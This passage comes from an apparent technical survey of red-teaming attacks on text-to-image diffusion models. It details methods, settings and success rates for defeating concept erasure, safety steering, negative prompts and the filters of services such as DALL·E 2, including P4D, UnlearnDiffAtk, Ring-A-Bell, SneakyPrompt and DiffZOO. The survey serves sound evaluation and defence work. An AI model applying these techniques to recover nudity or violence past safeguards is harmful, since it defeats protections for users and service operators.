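$S$ is the set of tokens in the vocabulary. Hsu and colleagues solve this with a genetic algorithm that starts from 200 random prompts and runs for 3,000 generations, changing tokens at random and mixing parts of different prompts. The survey by Zhang and colleagues wrongly lists Ring-A-Bell among the attacks that use gradients. The mistake is easy to make because many methods in this family use gradients, but the objective and the search procedure are separate choices.

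#### Results against erasure and steering

The main test used 95 prompts from I2P that often led to nudity, with one image per prompt. The concept vector came from 50 pairs of prompts, with $K = 16$ and $\eta = 3$. The table gives the share of images that NudeNet flagged, with no image filter running. The last column shows results from Hsu and colleagues, who kept Ring-A-Bell's objective but used PEZ to solve it.

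| Safeguard | Original prompts | QF-Attack | Ring-A-Bell, genetic search | Ring-A-Bell, PEZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.63% | 51.58% | 93.68% | 93.68% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) | 12.63% | 6.32% | 35.79% | 11.58% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 2.11% | 9.47% | 42.11% | 37.89% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong | 12.63% | 13.68% | 61.05% | 54.74% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | 30.53% | 28.42% | 91.58% | 87.37% |
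| Negative prompt | 4.21% | 5.26% | 34.74% | 56.84% |
| Concept Ablation | 58.95% | 56.84% | 89.47% | 92.63% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 37.89% | 37.89% | 68.42% | 74.74% |

Ring-A-Bell raised the count from 12 prompts to 34 against ESD, and from 2 to 40 against the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD-Max). Hsu and colleagues say that two other erasure methods, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not, don't remove nudity effectively in the first place.

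PEZ did far better against negative prompts, but genetic search did far better against ESD, where 11 of PEZ's prompts succeeded, compared with 12 of the original prompts. Most of the other gaps are too small to mean much, because with 95 prompts, a rate near 36% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. On a separate set of 250 longer prompts about violence, with Q16 as the judge, genetic search did better than PEZ against every safeguard.

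Turning on Stable Diffusion's image filter cut Ring-A-Bell's success from 35.79% to 9.47% against ESD and from 42.11% to 7.37% against SLD-Max. The objective doesn't include the filter, so the search doesn't favor prompts whose images would pass it. For violence, the filter cut success against ESD only from 54.0% to 49.2%, which fits Rando and colleagues' finding that it checks only for sexual content.

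Results also depend on the attack's settings, such as prompt length. Against ESD, prompts of 8, 16, 38 and 77 tokens brought back nudity in 14.74%, 35.79%, 29.47% and 20% of cases, respectively. For violence, 77 tokens worked better than 16 or 38. Hsu and colleagues also report a 55.79% success rate against ESD, but they count a prompt as successful if any of three settings works, so this rate isn't comparable with those in the table.

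Hsu and colleagues also show example images in which Ring-A-Bell prompts bring back harmless concepts. Cars reappear in a model trained with ESD not to draw them, and Van Gogh's style reappears in three models from which it had been erased. A later section covers their tests of some nudity and violence prompts on online services.

### Why a close embedding may not give the right picture

All these methods assume that prompts with similar embeddings lead to similar pictures. This is often true, but it can fail in several ways.

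A prompt's embedding sometimes reflects the rest of the sentence more than its subject. The MMP-Attack study filled 100 sentence templates with "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person", then compared the embeddings of the 400 prompts with those of the pictures they produced. The picture embeddings grouped by subject, but the prompt embeddings didn't, because "a cat is sitting on a bench in a park" can be closer to the same sentence about a dog than to another sentence about a cat. A search that gets close to the embedding of a similar sentence about a French horn might therefore match the bench and the park but miss the horn. This is why the attack adds a reference picture as a second target.

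Barring words from the search can cause a similar problem. MMA-Diffusion did relatively poorly on prompts about famous people, because their names were on the list of forbidden words. When the target was Joe Biden, the search found prompts close to it in the embedding space, but they often produced images of Barack Obama.

A search can also fit the encoder too closely. Wen and colleagues optimized soft prompts, which don't have to correspond to real tokens, directly against CLIP. Although these prompts had much more freedom than PEZ prompts and Stable Diffusion used the same text encoder, their images scored 0.408 on the LAION pictures, compared with 0.697 for PEZ. Longer hard prompts showed a milder version of the problem. Adding tokens always reduced the loss, but the generated images stopped improving, and about 16 tokens worked best.

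More recent work on breaking prompts shows that a large enough change in the embedding alters the picture, but a modest one may not. *CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reran the genetic version of QF-Attack on long, detailed prompts. The attack lowered the cosine similarity between the original and altered prompts from 1 to 0.797, but the CLIP score of the pictures stayed at 0.318, the same as without an attack. On short prompts, where the attack's five characters make up more of the text, the similarity fell to 0.600 and the CLIP score dropped from 0.279 to 0.257. The paper's own search, which also uses only the encoder, lowered the similarity on long prompts to 0.328 and the CLIP score to 0.253.

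#### When the safeguard changes the model

Erasure creates a more basic difficulty because ESD retrains the denoising network but leaves the text encoder unchanged. The words "a photo of a French horn" therefore have the same embedding before and after the horn is erased. A search targeting that embedding could match it perfectly with those words, and the erased model still wouldn't draw a horn. Ring-A-Bell may get around this by adding several times the usual amount of the concept, which moves the prompt outside the region that the erasure training covered. But the search can't check whether the prompt has moved far enough, since it never runs the denoising network.

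Other developers change the encoder instead. *TEA* (2026) describes an erasure method that retrains only the text encoder, which takes seconds. A tester who has the retrained encoder can search on it directly, but distances calculated with the original public version may no longer apply to the target.

Results for Ring-A-Bell therefore vary widely with the safeguard. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports success rates from 13.38% to 83.10% across the erasure methods it compares. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) presents an erasure method for newer flow-based models and tests it partly on three ready-made sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts. Fixed sets make it easy to compare defenses, but a low success rate on them may only mean that the old prompts don't suit the new model, and a new search could do better.

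Measured success also depends on the judge's criteria. In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested Ring-A-Bell against five erasure methods, using 200 nudity prompts from I2P. The erased concept sometimes came back, but Ring-A-Bell's success rate was zero for all five methods when an image also had to match the original prompt and reach a minimum visual quality. This stricter standard favors their own attack, a query-only loop that uses the same quality and matching scores to guide its search. But it also exposes a gap in Ring-A-Bell's objective, which rewards closeness to an embedding without evaluating the generated image. Komaei Koma and colleagues still use a concept vector, which they calculate with a separate text encoder, to suggest related words to the language model that writes their prompts.

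A failed prompt search against the text encoder is weak evidence that a concept is gone from the model. *TINA* (2026) argues that a model can keep its visual knowledge of a concept after losing the connection to the words, and proposes an attack that bypasses the text input. This leftover knowledge matters mainly in open models, whose users aren't limited to typed prompts.

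## Optimizing a prompt through the whole image model

A search that uses only the text encoder gets no information about a safeguard in the denoising network, so the tester has to include that network in the optimization. The most direct way would be to generate an image, score it for the target concept, and trace the gradient of that score back through every denoising step to the prompt. This requires storing the intermediate results of each step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models* that a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1 would need about 750 GB of memory.

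Their solution, the Shortcut Text Gradient, skips most of the chain. The model runs normally from pure noise down to some step, and the computer stores results only for the next $K$ steps. An estimate of the finished latent then replaces all the steps that remain. If $z_s$ is the latent at step $s$ and $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise predicted in it, the estimate is

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_s-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}}$$

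Here $\bar\alpha_s$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the noise grows. The formula subtracts the predicted noise and rescales what is left. With $K=1$, the gradient passes backwards through the denoising network only once.

Wang and colleagues used this to make Stable Diffusion misread ordinary prompts. ChatGPT supplied up to five substitutes for each word, and the researchers used the gradient to identify promising ones and an evolutionary search to choose the final combination. Human judges rated 44% of the attacks successful. These attacks aimed to make an ordinary model fail to follow a prompt, so this figure isn't comparable with success rates against erased models.

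The two best-known attacks on erased models, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, avoid the long chain of denoising steps. They add noise to a finished image of the forbidden concept and use a single prediction from the denoising network.

### P4D: copying an unprotected model

P4D uses two models: the safeguarded one and an ordinary one that still draws the concept. To look for a French horn in an erased model, the method of Chin and colleagues goes through these steps:

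1. Give the ordinary model a prompt $P$, such as "a photo of a French horn", and keep the picture.
2. Compress the picture into a latent and add the noise for some time step $t$, which gives $z_t$.
3. Have the ordinary model predict the noise in $z_t$ from the prompt $P$.
4. Have the safeguarded model predict the noise in the same $z_t$ from a candidate prompt $\hat P$.
5. Change $\hat P$ to bring the second prediction closer to the first, and repeat.

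The loss is the squared distance between the two predictions:

$$\mathcal L(\hat P)=\left\|\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c_P,t)-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c_{\hat P},t)\right\|_2^2$$

The ordinary model has fixed weights $\theta$, and the safeguarded model has fixed weights $\theta'$. The text encoder outputs $c_P$ for prompt $P$ and $c_{\hat P}$ for prompt $\hat P$. If both models predict the same noise, they will remove the same noise and should produce similar images.

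P4D uses PEZ's projection to keep its prompts typeable. It updates each prompt 3,000 times. Every 50 updates, it generates a picture with the safeguarded model and keeps the prompt if the picture is the closest so far to the original. An encoder-only search lacks this check, so it can select a prompt on its embedding alone.

P4D has two variants. P4D-N builds a new prompt from 16 random tokens. P4D-K keeps the original prompt and inserts a trainable token after every three of its tokens.

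Chin and colleagues tested only prompts for which the ordinary model drew the concept in at least one of three images and the safeguarded model never did. The success rate without an attack is therefore zero. For Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), this selection left 361 nudity prompts, 91 car prompts and 200 French horn prompts. The French horn prompts all have the same wording and differ only in their starting noise.

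| Search against ESD | Nudity | Car | French horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random tokens | 0.95% | 4.68% | 0.50% |
| Random tokens inserted into the original prompt | 14.13% | 22.71% | 18.85% |
| Original words in random order | 11.36% | 22.47% | 14.65% |
| Soft prompt of 16 embeddings | 13.32% | 33.73% | 25.02% |
| Soft embeddings inserted into the original prompt | 27.68% | 41.54% | 30.14% |
| P4D-N | 50.65% | 40.42% | 62.62% |
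| P4D-K | 47.19% | 34.87% | 29.50% |
| Either P4D variant | 66.58% | 56.64% | 72.74% |

For nudity, both variants did far better than random changes. For French horns, P4D-K beat random insertion by only about 11 percentage points, so much of its success came from disturbing the prompt at all. The combined rate of 66.58% shows that the two variants succeed on partly different prompts, but it also gives the attack two tries at each one. Adding more tries raises it further: P4D-N runs with 8, 16 and 32 tokens together reached 77.91%. (The decimals deserve some caution, since 62.62% of 200 isn't a whole number of prompts.)

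People also checked the images that the classifiers had flagged. For French horns, 96% of the flags on images from 16 random tokens were wrong, compared with 11% for P4D-N. Chin and colleagues link the false alarms to odd images unlike the classifier's training data. This is a good reason to look at the images from any attack that produces gibberish prompts.

The prompts usually worked with other starting noise too. Chin and colleagues reran each successful P4D-N prompt on ESD with ten new random seeds, and an average of 7.4 seeds per prompt produced a forbidden image.

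### Why did soft prompts do worse?

On nudity, soft prompts succeeded far less often than projected ones, 13.32% against 50.65% when the search started from scratch. This is surprising because the best soft prompt should have a loss at least as low as the best hard prompt. A soft prompt may use the embeddings of real tokens, so every hard prompt is also a soft prompt.

Chin and colleagues don't explain this. The soft prompts may fit the loss too well. The loss compares predictions on noisy versions of one picture, and a freely chosen embedding may match those predictions while lying far from anything the denoising network was trained on. The match may not hold when the network starts from pure noise. Projection would guard against this by restricting the prompt to real tokens. Wen and colleagues' experiment with CLIP, in which soft prompts had more freedom but gave worse pictures, is consistent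 with this explanation. The soft searches may also have needed a different step size or more updates.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Soft embeddings inserted into car prompts beat P4D-K by 41.54% to 34.87%, and the same comparison for French horns was almost a tie. Learned embeddings were also effective in *M-ErasureBench* (2025), which tested concept-erased models with text prompts, learned embeddings and latents recovered from real pictures. The models suppressed an erased concept when given simple text but failed with the other two inputs, which brought back an erased airplane. The poor results in Chin and colleagues' table therefore apply to one way of optimizing soft prompts and don't show that projection makes attacks stronger in general.

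### Information obfuscation

P4D found more working prompts against the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion when the steering was off during the search. Chin and colleagues call this effect "information obfuscation" and also saw it at a weaker setting and with a negative prompt. The safeguard was always on for the final test.

| Safeguard and search | Safeguard on during search | Safeguard off during search |
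|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max: P4D-N | 25.67% | 40.98% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max: P4D-K | 38.69% | 39.11% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong: P4D-N | 34.03% | 50.25% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong: P4D-K | 37.84% | 42.79% |
| Negative prompt: P4D-N | 25.44% | 27.93% |
| Negative prompt: P4D-K | 20.36% | 32.46% |

All six rates went up, though the smallest changes could easily be due to chance. Chin and colleagues suspect that the steering narrows the range of prompts the search can usefully explore. They compare this to "obfuscated gradients", a problem that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described in 2018 for image classifiers. Some defenses that had seemed strong only made the gradient uninformative, and attacks that worked around the gradient broke them.

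Safe Latent Diffusion does not change the model's weights, so with the steering off, both predictions in P4D's loss come from the same network. The search therefore uses no information about the safeguard. It looks for other words that have the same effect as the original prompt, and many of those words happen to get past the steering.

This doesn't work nearly as well against erasure. Only 17.78% of the P4D-N prompts found for the Max setting with the steering off also succeeded against ESD, while 94.90% of the prompts found on ESD succeeded against the Max setting. The search does much better against a safeguard in the weights if its loss includes those weights.

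If a safeguard is a separate piece of code, it makes sense for a tester to run the search twice, once with the safeguard on and once with it off. A prompt then counts as a success if either search finds a version that works on the complete system.

### UnlearnDiffAtk: using the erased model as a classifier

P4D needs an ordinary model to copy, and a tester may not have one. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement with an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses a diffusion model's ability to classify pictures as well as generate them. If a picture shows a French horn, a prompt about French horns should help the model predict the noise added to the picture more than a prompt about soup would.

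Let $x$ be a target picture of the erased concept. The erased model's average error in predicting the noise, given a prompt $P$, is

$$D(P)=\mathbb E_{\epsilon,t}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c_P,t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the latent of $x$ after adding the noise $\epsilon$. This is the training loss from the first section for a single picture, but now the weights stay fixed and the prompt changes.

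The attack follows from this in four steps.

**Bayes' rule.** Suppose the picture must belong to one of several prompts $P_1, P_2, \dots$ and that all are equally likely beforehand. Then the probability that it belongs to $P_i$ depends only on how likely each prompt is to produce the picture:

$$p(P_i\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid P_i)}{\sum_j p(x\mid P_j)}$$

The likelihood $p(x\mid P)$ is hard to compute for a diffusion model, but a low denoising error $D(P)$ goes with a high likelihood. The diffusion classifier therefore approximates $p(x\mid P)$ as proportional to $e^{-D(P)}$.

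**Differences between errors.** Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{-D(\hat P)}$ gives the probability for a candidate attack prompt $\hat P$:

$$p(\hat P\mid x)=\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{\,D(\hat P)-D(P_j)}}$$

**Dropping the alternatives.** The term that compares $\hat P$ with itself is always 1. Every other term equals $e^{D(\hat P)}$ times $e^{-D(P_j)}$, and the second factor doesn't change when the tester edits $\hat P$. The only way to raise the probability is therefore to lower $D(\hat P)$, so the whole problem reduces to

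$$\min_{\hat P}\ D(\hat P)$$

Zhang and colleagues derive the same objective from an upper bound and show that the bound is exact when there are only two prompts to choose from. The factorization above gives the objective exactly for any number of fixed alternatives.

Suppose an erased model is given a noisy image of a French horn. Its error is 4 with the prompt "a photo of a French horn" and 3 with "a bowl of soup". If only these two prompts are compared, the probability of the horn prompt is $1/(1+e^{4-3})$, or 27%. If the search finds a strange prompt with an error of 2, its probability against the soup prompt is $1/(1+e^{2-3})$, or 73%. The tester can tell that an error of 2 is better than 4 without calculating the error for the soup prompt.

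P4D pulls the erased model's prediction towards another model's, while UnlearnDiffAtk pulls it towards the true noise, which the tester knows because they added it. This answers two of Hsu and colleagues' objections to P4D, since UnlearnDiffAtk needs neither an unprotected model nor one with a similar architecture. It still needs the erased model's weights and an average over random noise.

The target picture can come from anywhere. By default, Zhang and colleagues generated it with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model from which ESD had erased the concepts. When they used pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead, the success rate for churches stayed at 60% and the rate for nudity fell from 76.05% to 73.94%.

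#### How it compares with P4D

UnlearnDiffAtk places three to five new tokens in front of the original prompt. It samples 50 time steps and makes 40 updates at each, projecting the result onto real tokens. Zhang and colleagues gave P4D the same kind of short prefix, so their comparison is mainly between the two objectives and doesn't test P4D as Chin and colleagues designed it.

| Concept erased with ESD | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
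|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% |
| Van Gogh's style, classifier's first guess | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Nudity | 20.42% | 69.71% | 76.05% |

Each object and Van Gogh had 50 prompts, so for church, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 30 and P4D on 28. Across all four objects, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 87 of 200 prompts and P4D on 76. For nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk led by nine prompts out of 142. The two were nearly equal for violence and illegal activity, and P4D did slightly better against one of the methods for erasing Van Gogh's style. UnlearnDiffAtk's advantage is small, but it took about a quarter less computing time.

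These rates include prompts that already worked without an attack, whereas Chin and colleagues removed such prompts before calculating the rates in their table. The difference between 50.65% in one study and 76.05% in the other therefore doesn't show that UnlearnDiffAtk is 50% stronger.

Zhang and colleagues also tested random text with a budget of 40 tries, which succeeded on 57.75% of the nudity prompts. Of the 142 prompts, 29 worked unchanged, 82 worked with random text, and 108 worked with UnlearnDiffAtk. Random text therefore achieved about two thirds of UnlearnDiffAtk's improvement over the unchanged prompts, without using gradients.

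Chin and colleagues had already tested almost the same objective as a baseline for P4D. They used PEZ to find tokens that minimized the safeguarded model's error in predicting the true noise. This baseline succeeded on 26.59% of the nudity prompts against ESD, about half of P4D-N's rate. They took this as evidence that a search benefits from information about both models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the one-model objective did as well or better. The most likely reason for the disagreement is how each attack set up its prompt, which may matter as much as the choice of loss. PEZ started from random tokens, while UnlearnDiffAtk kept the whole original prompt and only had to find a few words to put in front of it.

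### Erasure methods that train against attacks

A developer can use the prompts a search finds to improve the safeguard. Chin and colleagues tried a very simple version of this by adding P4D's successful prompts to the model's negative prompt and running P4D again. The success rate fell from 20.36% to 10.05% for P4D-K and from 25.44% to 19.62% for P4D-N.

Adversarial concept erasure makes this search part of training. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin et al., 2025) describes a loop in which the developer searches for embeddings that still bring the concept back, erases what they reveal, and searches again. *TINA* lists RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO among these methods.

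The results vary widely. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) retrains four erasure methods with adaptively chosen noise, so that erasure depends less on the starting noise. The success rates below are for UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity.

| Erasure method | Original training | With adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76.35% | 23.28% |
| EAP | 21.74% | 15.58% |
| Receler | 19.14% | 11.88% |
| ACE | 2.81% | 2.42% |

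The first figure for ESD is almost the same as the 76.05% Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023, so the attack seems to give repeatable results. Reported success rates also depend heavily on the defense, as UnlearnDiffAtk is strong against ESD but almost never works against ACE.

*AEGIS* (2026) reports that AdvUnlearn still fails against UnlearnDiffAtk, even though AdvUnlearn includes adversarial prompts in its training. The paper also describes a trade-off in existing methods, where stronger erasure does more damage to other images.

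In an extreme case from *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used SAeUron to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier no longer found the style in any image, but the edited model also stopped drawing apples, cups, sofas, bicycles and dogs. No prompt search would recover the style from a model in that state, and a success rate of zero would be worthless as a safety result.

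They also adapted ESD to Stable Diffusion 3. Without any attack, it removed six test concepts from an average of 95.83% of images, much better than the failure *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* had reported for unsafe content. Quality again suffered, and the average CLIP-based score for how well pictures matched ordinary captions fell from 25.37 to 21.36.

#### A success rate of zero

Semantic Surgery is a useful test case because UnlearnDiffAtk failed against it completely. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, leave the model's weights unchanged and edit each prompt's embedding before the denoising begins. They measure the cosine similarity $a$ between the prompt's embedding and a direction that represents the banned concept, and turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

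$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-\beta)/0.02}}$$

If the score reaches 0.5, which happens when $a$ reaches the threshold $\beta$, the system subtracts the concept's direction from the embedding in proportion to the score. Otherwise it leaves the prompt unchanged.

Against this system, an adapted version of UnlearnDiffAtk had a success rate of 0.0%, and 380 Ring-A-Bell prompts had a rate of 1.05%. Xiong and colleagues attribute these low rates to the "binary gate" that the score creates. To succeed, a prompt would have to make the model draw the concept while keeping its embedding on the harmless side of the threshold, and they think these two requirements contradict each other.

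That may be right, but the same gate could also leave a gradient search with little guidance on how to lower the score, which changes very steeply near the threshold and hardly at all elsewhere. When $a$ is 0.1 above $\beta$, the score is already 0.993 and its slope is less than 3% of the maximum. This is close to the situation in which Chin and colleagues found information obfuscation. Their remedy, searching with the gate off and then testing with it on, would be easy to try here. Another option is a genetic search, which needs no gradient.

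And as with any safeguard outside the weights, anyone who downloads the model can delete the gate.

#### Old prompts and default budgets

Some attack success rates are low because the attack is weak. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) compares erasure methods on SDXL-Turbo using prompts generated by UnlearnDiffAtk. UCE had some of the lowest attack success rates despite being fairly weak in ordinary tests, while SAeUron did well in those tests but worse under attack. The paper attributes this to the attack's limited transfer between models and calls for prompts made for SDXL-Turbo.

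The attack's optimization budget also matters. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) evaluates its defense with 50 time steps and 40 iterations, the same settings Zhang and colleagues chose in 2023. Shared settings make defenses easier to compare, but a developer who wants to know how a model would hold up against a determined attacker should also check whether the attack's success rate keeps rising with a larger budget.

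### Stronger attacks that go beyond prompts

*VisualErase* (2026) describes how attacks on erased models have progressed from searching for real words, to optimizing embeddings, to using no text at all. Each step gives the tester more freedom but is further from what a customer can do.

Li and colleagues' method, IVO, optimizes the starting noise and keeps the prompt fixed. It runs the diffusion process in reverse on a picture of the erased concept to find a starting latent that would lead to that picture. It then adjusts this latent until the erased model's predictions match the original model's for the same prompt. P4D uses a similar idea but changes the prompt instead. Across eight erasure methods, Li and colleagues found IVO more effective than P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk, Ring-A-Bell and RECALL, an attack that optimizes an image used to guide generation.

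This comparison calls for caution because IVO starts from five reference pictures per prompt and produces 30 candidate images, and an attack counts as successful if the detector finds the concept in any of the 30. Its starting latents also come from pictures of the concept, so, as with retraining, some of what appears in the result may come from those pictures rather than from what the erased model kept.

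Other tests need no optimization. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which many erased models still showed traces of the concept when they filled in missing parts of pictures or completed partly denoised ones. According to *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026), erased concepts can also return after harmless retraining or a change in the sampling procedure.

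An attacker with the weights can also edit them. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) does this without outside pictures of the concept. Under a strict definition of nudity, its average success rate was 50.47% on concept-erased versions of FLUX and 40.29% on concept-erased versions of Stable Diffusion.

So in late 2026, some erased models resist prompt searches well, but several other routes still recover concepts from many of them.

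### Interpreting a failed search

If a person confirms that an optimized prompt produced the erased concept, the model can still generate that concept, however many other searches fail.

A failed search shows only that the attack didn't find a working prompt with the loss, budget and starting prompts it used, and one may still exist. Even if an attack fails on all 50 prompts in a test, its true success rate on similar prompts could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

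There are several possible reasons for a failure, and the tester can check most of them:

- The code or settings may be wrong. Running the same search on ESD should give a high success rate; if it doesn't, the fault is probably in the test.
- The safeguard may be hiding the gradient. Searching with it switched off, or without gradients, can reveal this.
- The search may have stopped too early or started in a bad place. More updates, other prompt lengths and new random tokens would help.
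- The model may have lost the ability to draw much else. Prompts for unrelated objects will show whether it has.
- The words may no longer reach the concept, although the weights still contain it. Learned embeddings and recovered latents can test for this, with the caution that they bring in information of their own.

Averages across attacks can also hide a weakness. If one attack succeeds on 60% of prompts and four others never succeed, the average is only 12%. The worst case is more useful to a developer, because an attacker can choose whichever method works. Li and colleagues define a model's resistance by its worst result over a set of attacks, though their main claim for their own erasure method, CeFlune, is that it has the lowest average.

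## Running a query-only loop driven by scores

Every search described so far uses at least part of a model's weights. A customer of a closed service can't access the weights and sees only the response to each prompt. One response reveals very little, but a program can send hundreds of prompts and use the results to choose what to try next.

### The common loop

Suppose a service bans French horns, and a tester wants to find a prompt that still produces one. The tester has a detector that gives each image a horn score from 0 to 1. The loop has five steps:

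1. Propose a prompt, often by changing a seed prompt that a person wrote.
2. Send it to the target, which returns an image or a refusal.
3. Score the image with the detector, and decide how to count a refusal.
4. Use the result to update whatever generates the prompts.
5. Stop if the score is high enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The published methods differ most in step 4, but step 3 also takes some care. The same prompt gives a different picture each time, so one high score may be luck. Averaging the scores of several images helps, but each image uses a query. The loop also optimizes the detector's score, which isn't quite the same as optimizing for horns. If the detector mistakes trombones for French horns, the loop may settle on trombones and still get high scores. A second detector or a person should therefore check the final images.

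Refusals are hard to score because they return no image. Scoring every refusal as zero would give a perfect image of a French horn that the filter blocked the same score as an unrelated image.

### SneakyPrompt: replacing words by trial and reward

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) starts from a prompt that a safety filter blocks and replaces only the words that seem responsible. It first looks for words on a list of sensitive terms. If it finds none, it removes each word in turn and uses a text classifier to measure how much safer the prompt becomes. It then replaces the word whose removal made the biggest difference first.

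The replacement is a string of three tokens from CLIP's vocabulary, each at most ten characters long. About 29,000 tokens qualify, which gives roughly 25 trillion possible strings for each word. Most are gibberish to a person, but an image model may still draw something recognizable from them. In a harmless demonstration, Yang and colleagues put a filter for cats and dogs on DALL·E 2. Replacing "cat" with the made-up word "thwif" got the prompt past the filter, and the model still drew a cat.

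SneakyPrompt chooses the strings by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. A small neural network assigns a probability to each token, and the program samples a string from these probabilities and sends the new prompt. The reward $r$ depends on the reply:

$$r=\begin{cases}\cos(\text{image},\ \text{original prompt}) & \text{if an image comes back}\\[2pt] -\dfrac{q}{10\,Q} & \text{if the filter blocks it}\end{cases}$$

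Here $q$ is the number of the attempt and $Q$ is the maximum, which is 60. The similarity comes from a CLIP model that the tester holds, a surrogate encoder of the kind that a later section covers. The network then updates its weights to reduce

$$-r\,\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability it had given to the string it tried. A positive reward makes that string more likely next time, and a negative reward makes it less likely. A refusal on the sixth attempt costs only 0.01, while one on the sixtieth costs 0.1, so early refusals hardly change the network.

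The search ends when the similarity reaches 0.26. After five refusals in a row, the program picks one more word to replace and starts again. It gives up and returns its best image so far, if it has one, when the reward stops changing, when it has replaced 30% of the words, or after 60 attempts. (The 2023 paper gets some of these comparisons backwards. This account follows its formal definition of success.)

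#### Results on Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2

The main tests used 200 prompts that ChatGPT wrote. Yang and colleagues compared how reinforcement learning and three simpler searches performed against Stable Diffusion's own image filter. Brute force tries strings at random, while greedy and beam search build them one token at a time.

| Search | Bypass rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 9.5 |
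| Brute force | 100% | 1,094 |
| Beam search | 87.42% | 405 |
| Greedy search | 78.21% | 189 |

The saving in queries is large, but reinforcement learning may not account for all of it. Nine or ten attempts are very little data for training a neural network. SneakyPrompt also stops at the first string that is good enough, while the brute-force version tries many strings and keeps the best. Random search with the same stopping rule would have been a fairer comparison.

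Of the six filters tested on Stable Diffusion, a text classifier had the lowest bypass rate, at 78.84%. Yang and colleagues suggest that larger filters are more robust, but the evidence for a general trend is weak because the text classifier was by far the largest, with 67 million parameters compared with 2.3 million or fewer for the others.

Yang and colleagues tested one closed service, DALL·E 2. SneakyPrompt bypassed its filter at a rate of 57.15%, using an average of 24.49 queries (standard deviation 20.85). They define the bypass rate as successful prompts divided by total queries, but they can't have calculated it that way, because at 24 queries per prompt the rate could not exceed about 4%. The 57.15% is more likely the share of starting prompts for which the search found a working version.

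Prompts that worked once on DALL·E 2 worked every time Yang and colleagues reused them. On Stable Diffusion, reused prompts always worked against text filters, but only 59% to 72% worked again against filters that check the image, because new starting noise produced a different picture. The DALL·E 2 filter may therefore have relied mainly on the text. Nobody can rerun the test now because the service has been retired.

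### DiffZOO: estimating a slope from scores

A white-box search calculates its gradient from the weights, whereas *DiffZOO* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) estimates one from scores alone, using zeroth-order optimization. This method nudges a number up and then down to see which way the score moves.

DiffZOO adjusts the probabilities of word substitutions because probabilities, unlike words, can change by small amounts. For each word in the seed prompt, it gets 20 possible substitutes from the language model BERT. Each word has a probability $z$ of being replaced, and each substitute has a weight that determines how often DiffZOO picks it. DiffZOO samples from these probabilities to produce a prompt.

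If $s(z)$ is the detector's score, the estimated slope is

$$\frac{s(z+\delta)-s(z-\delta)}{2\delta}$$

Suppose the seed prompt is "a brass instrument on a table", and the probability of replacing "brass" is 0.5. The tester tries 0.6 and 0.4, so $\delta$ is 0.1. The French-horn detector returns 0.30 for the first prompt and 0.22 for the second. The slope is (0.30 − 0.22) / 0.2 = 0.4, and it took two queries to estimate. Because the slope is positive, the program should replace "brass" more often. With a step size of 0.05, the probability would rise by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, to 0.52. (DiffZOO uses Adam, a standard method that also adjusts the size of each step to the slopes seen so far.)

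This estimate is sensitive to random variation in the score. If the score typically varies by 0.05 between images, the estimated slope will typically shift by about 0.35, almost as much as the estimate itself. Averaging many pairs reduces the error. DiffZOO combines 192 pairs at each of up to five steps, so a search that runs all five steps makes at least 1,920 queries.

DiffZOO's published settings make the problem much worse because they use a $\delta$ of around 0.00001. A change that small rarely affects which words the program picks, so nearly all the difference between the two scores comes from chance. A chance difference of 0.01 would give a slope of 500. Adam keeps the steps to a reasonable size, but their direction may be close to random.

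#### How much the slope adds

Dang and colleagues included a useful control that tests as many candidate prompts as DiffZOO but substitutes words at random, without estimating a slope. The table shows average success rates across six safeguards, with 100 prompts for each type of content.

| Content | No attack | Random substitutes | DiffZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21% | 50% | 58% |
| Violence | 6% | 80% | 93% |

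Random substitution accounts for about three quarters of the improvement on nudity and 85% on violence. It took about two hours, compared with 40 hours for DiffZOO on nudity and 32 on violence. Similarly, random text achieved about two thirds of UnlearnDiffAtk's improvement. In both cases, much of the attack's success came from trying many variations.

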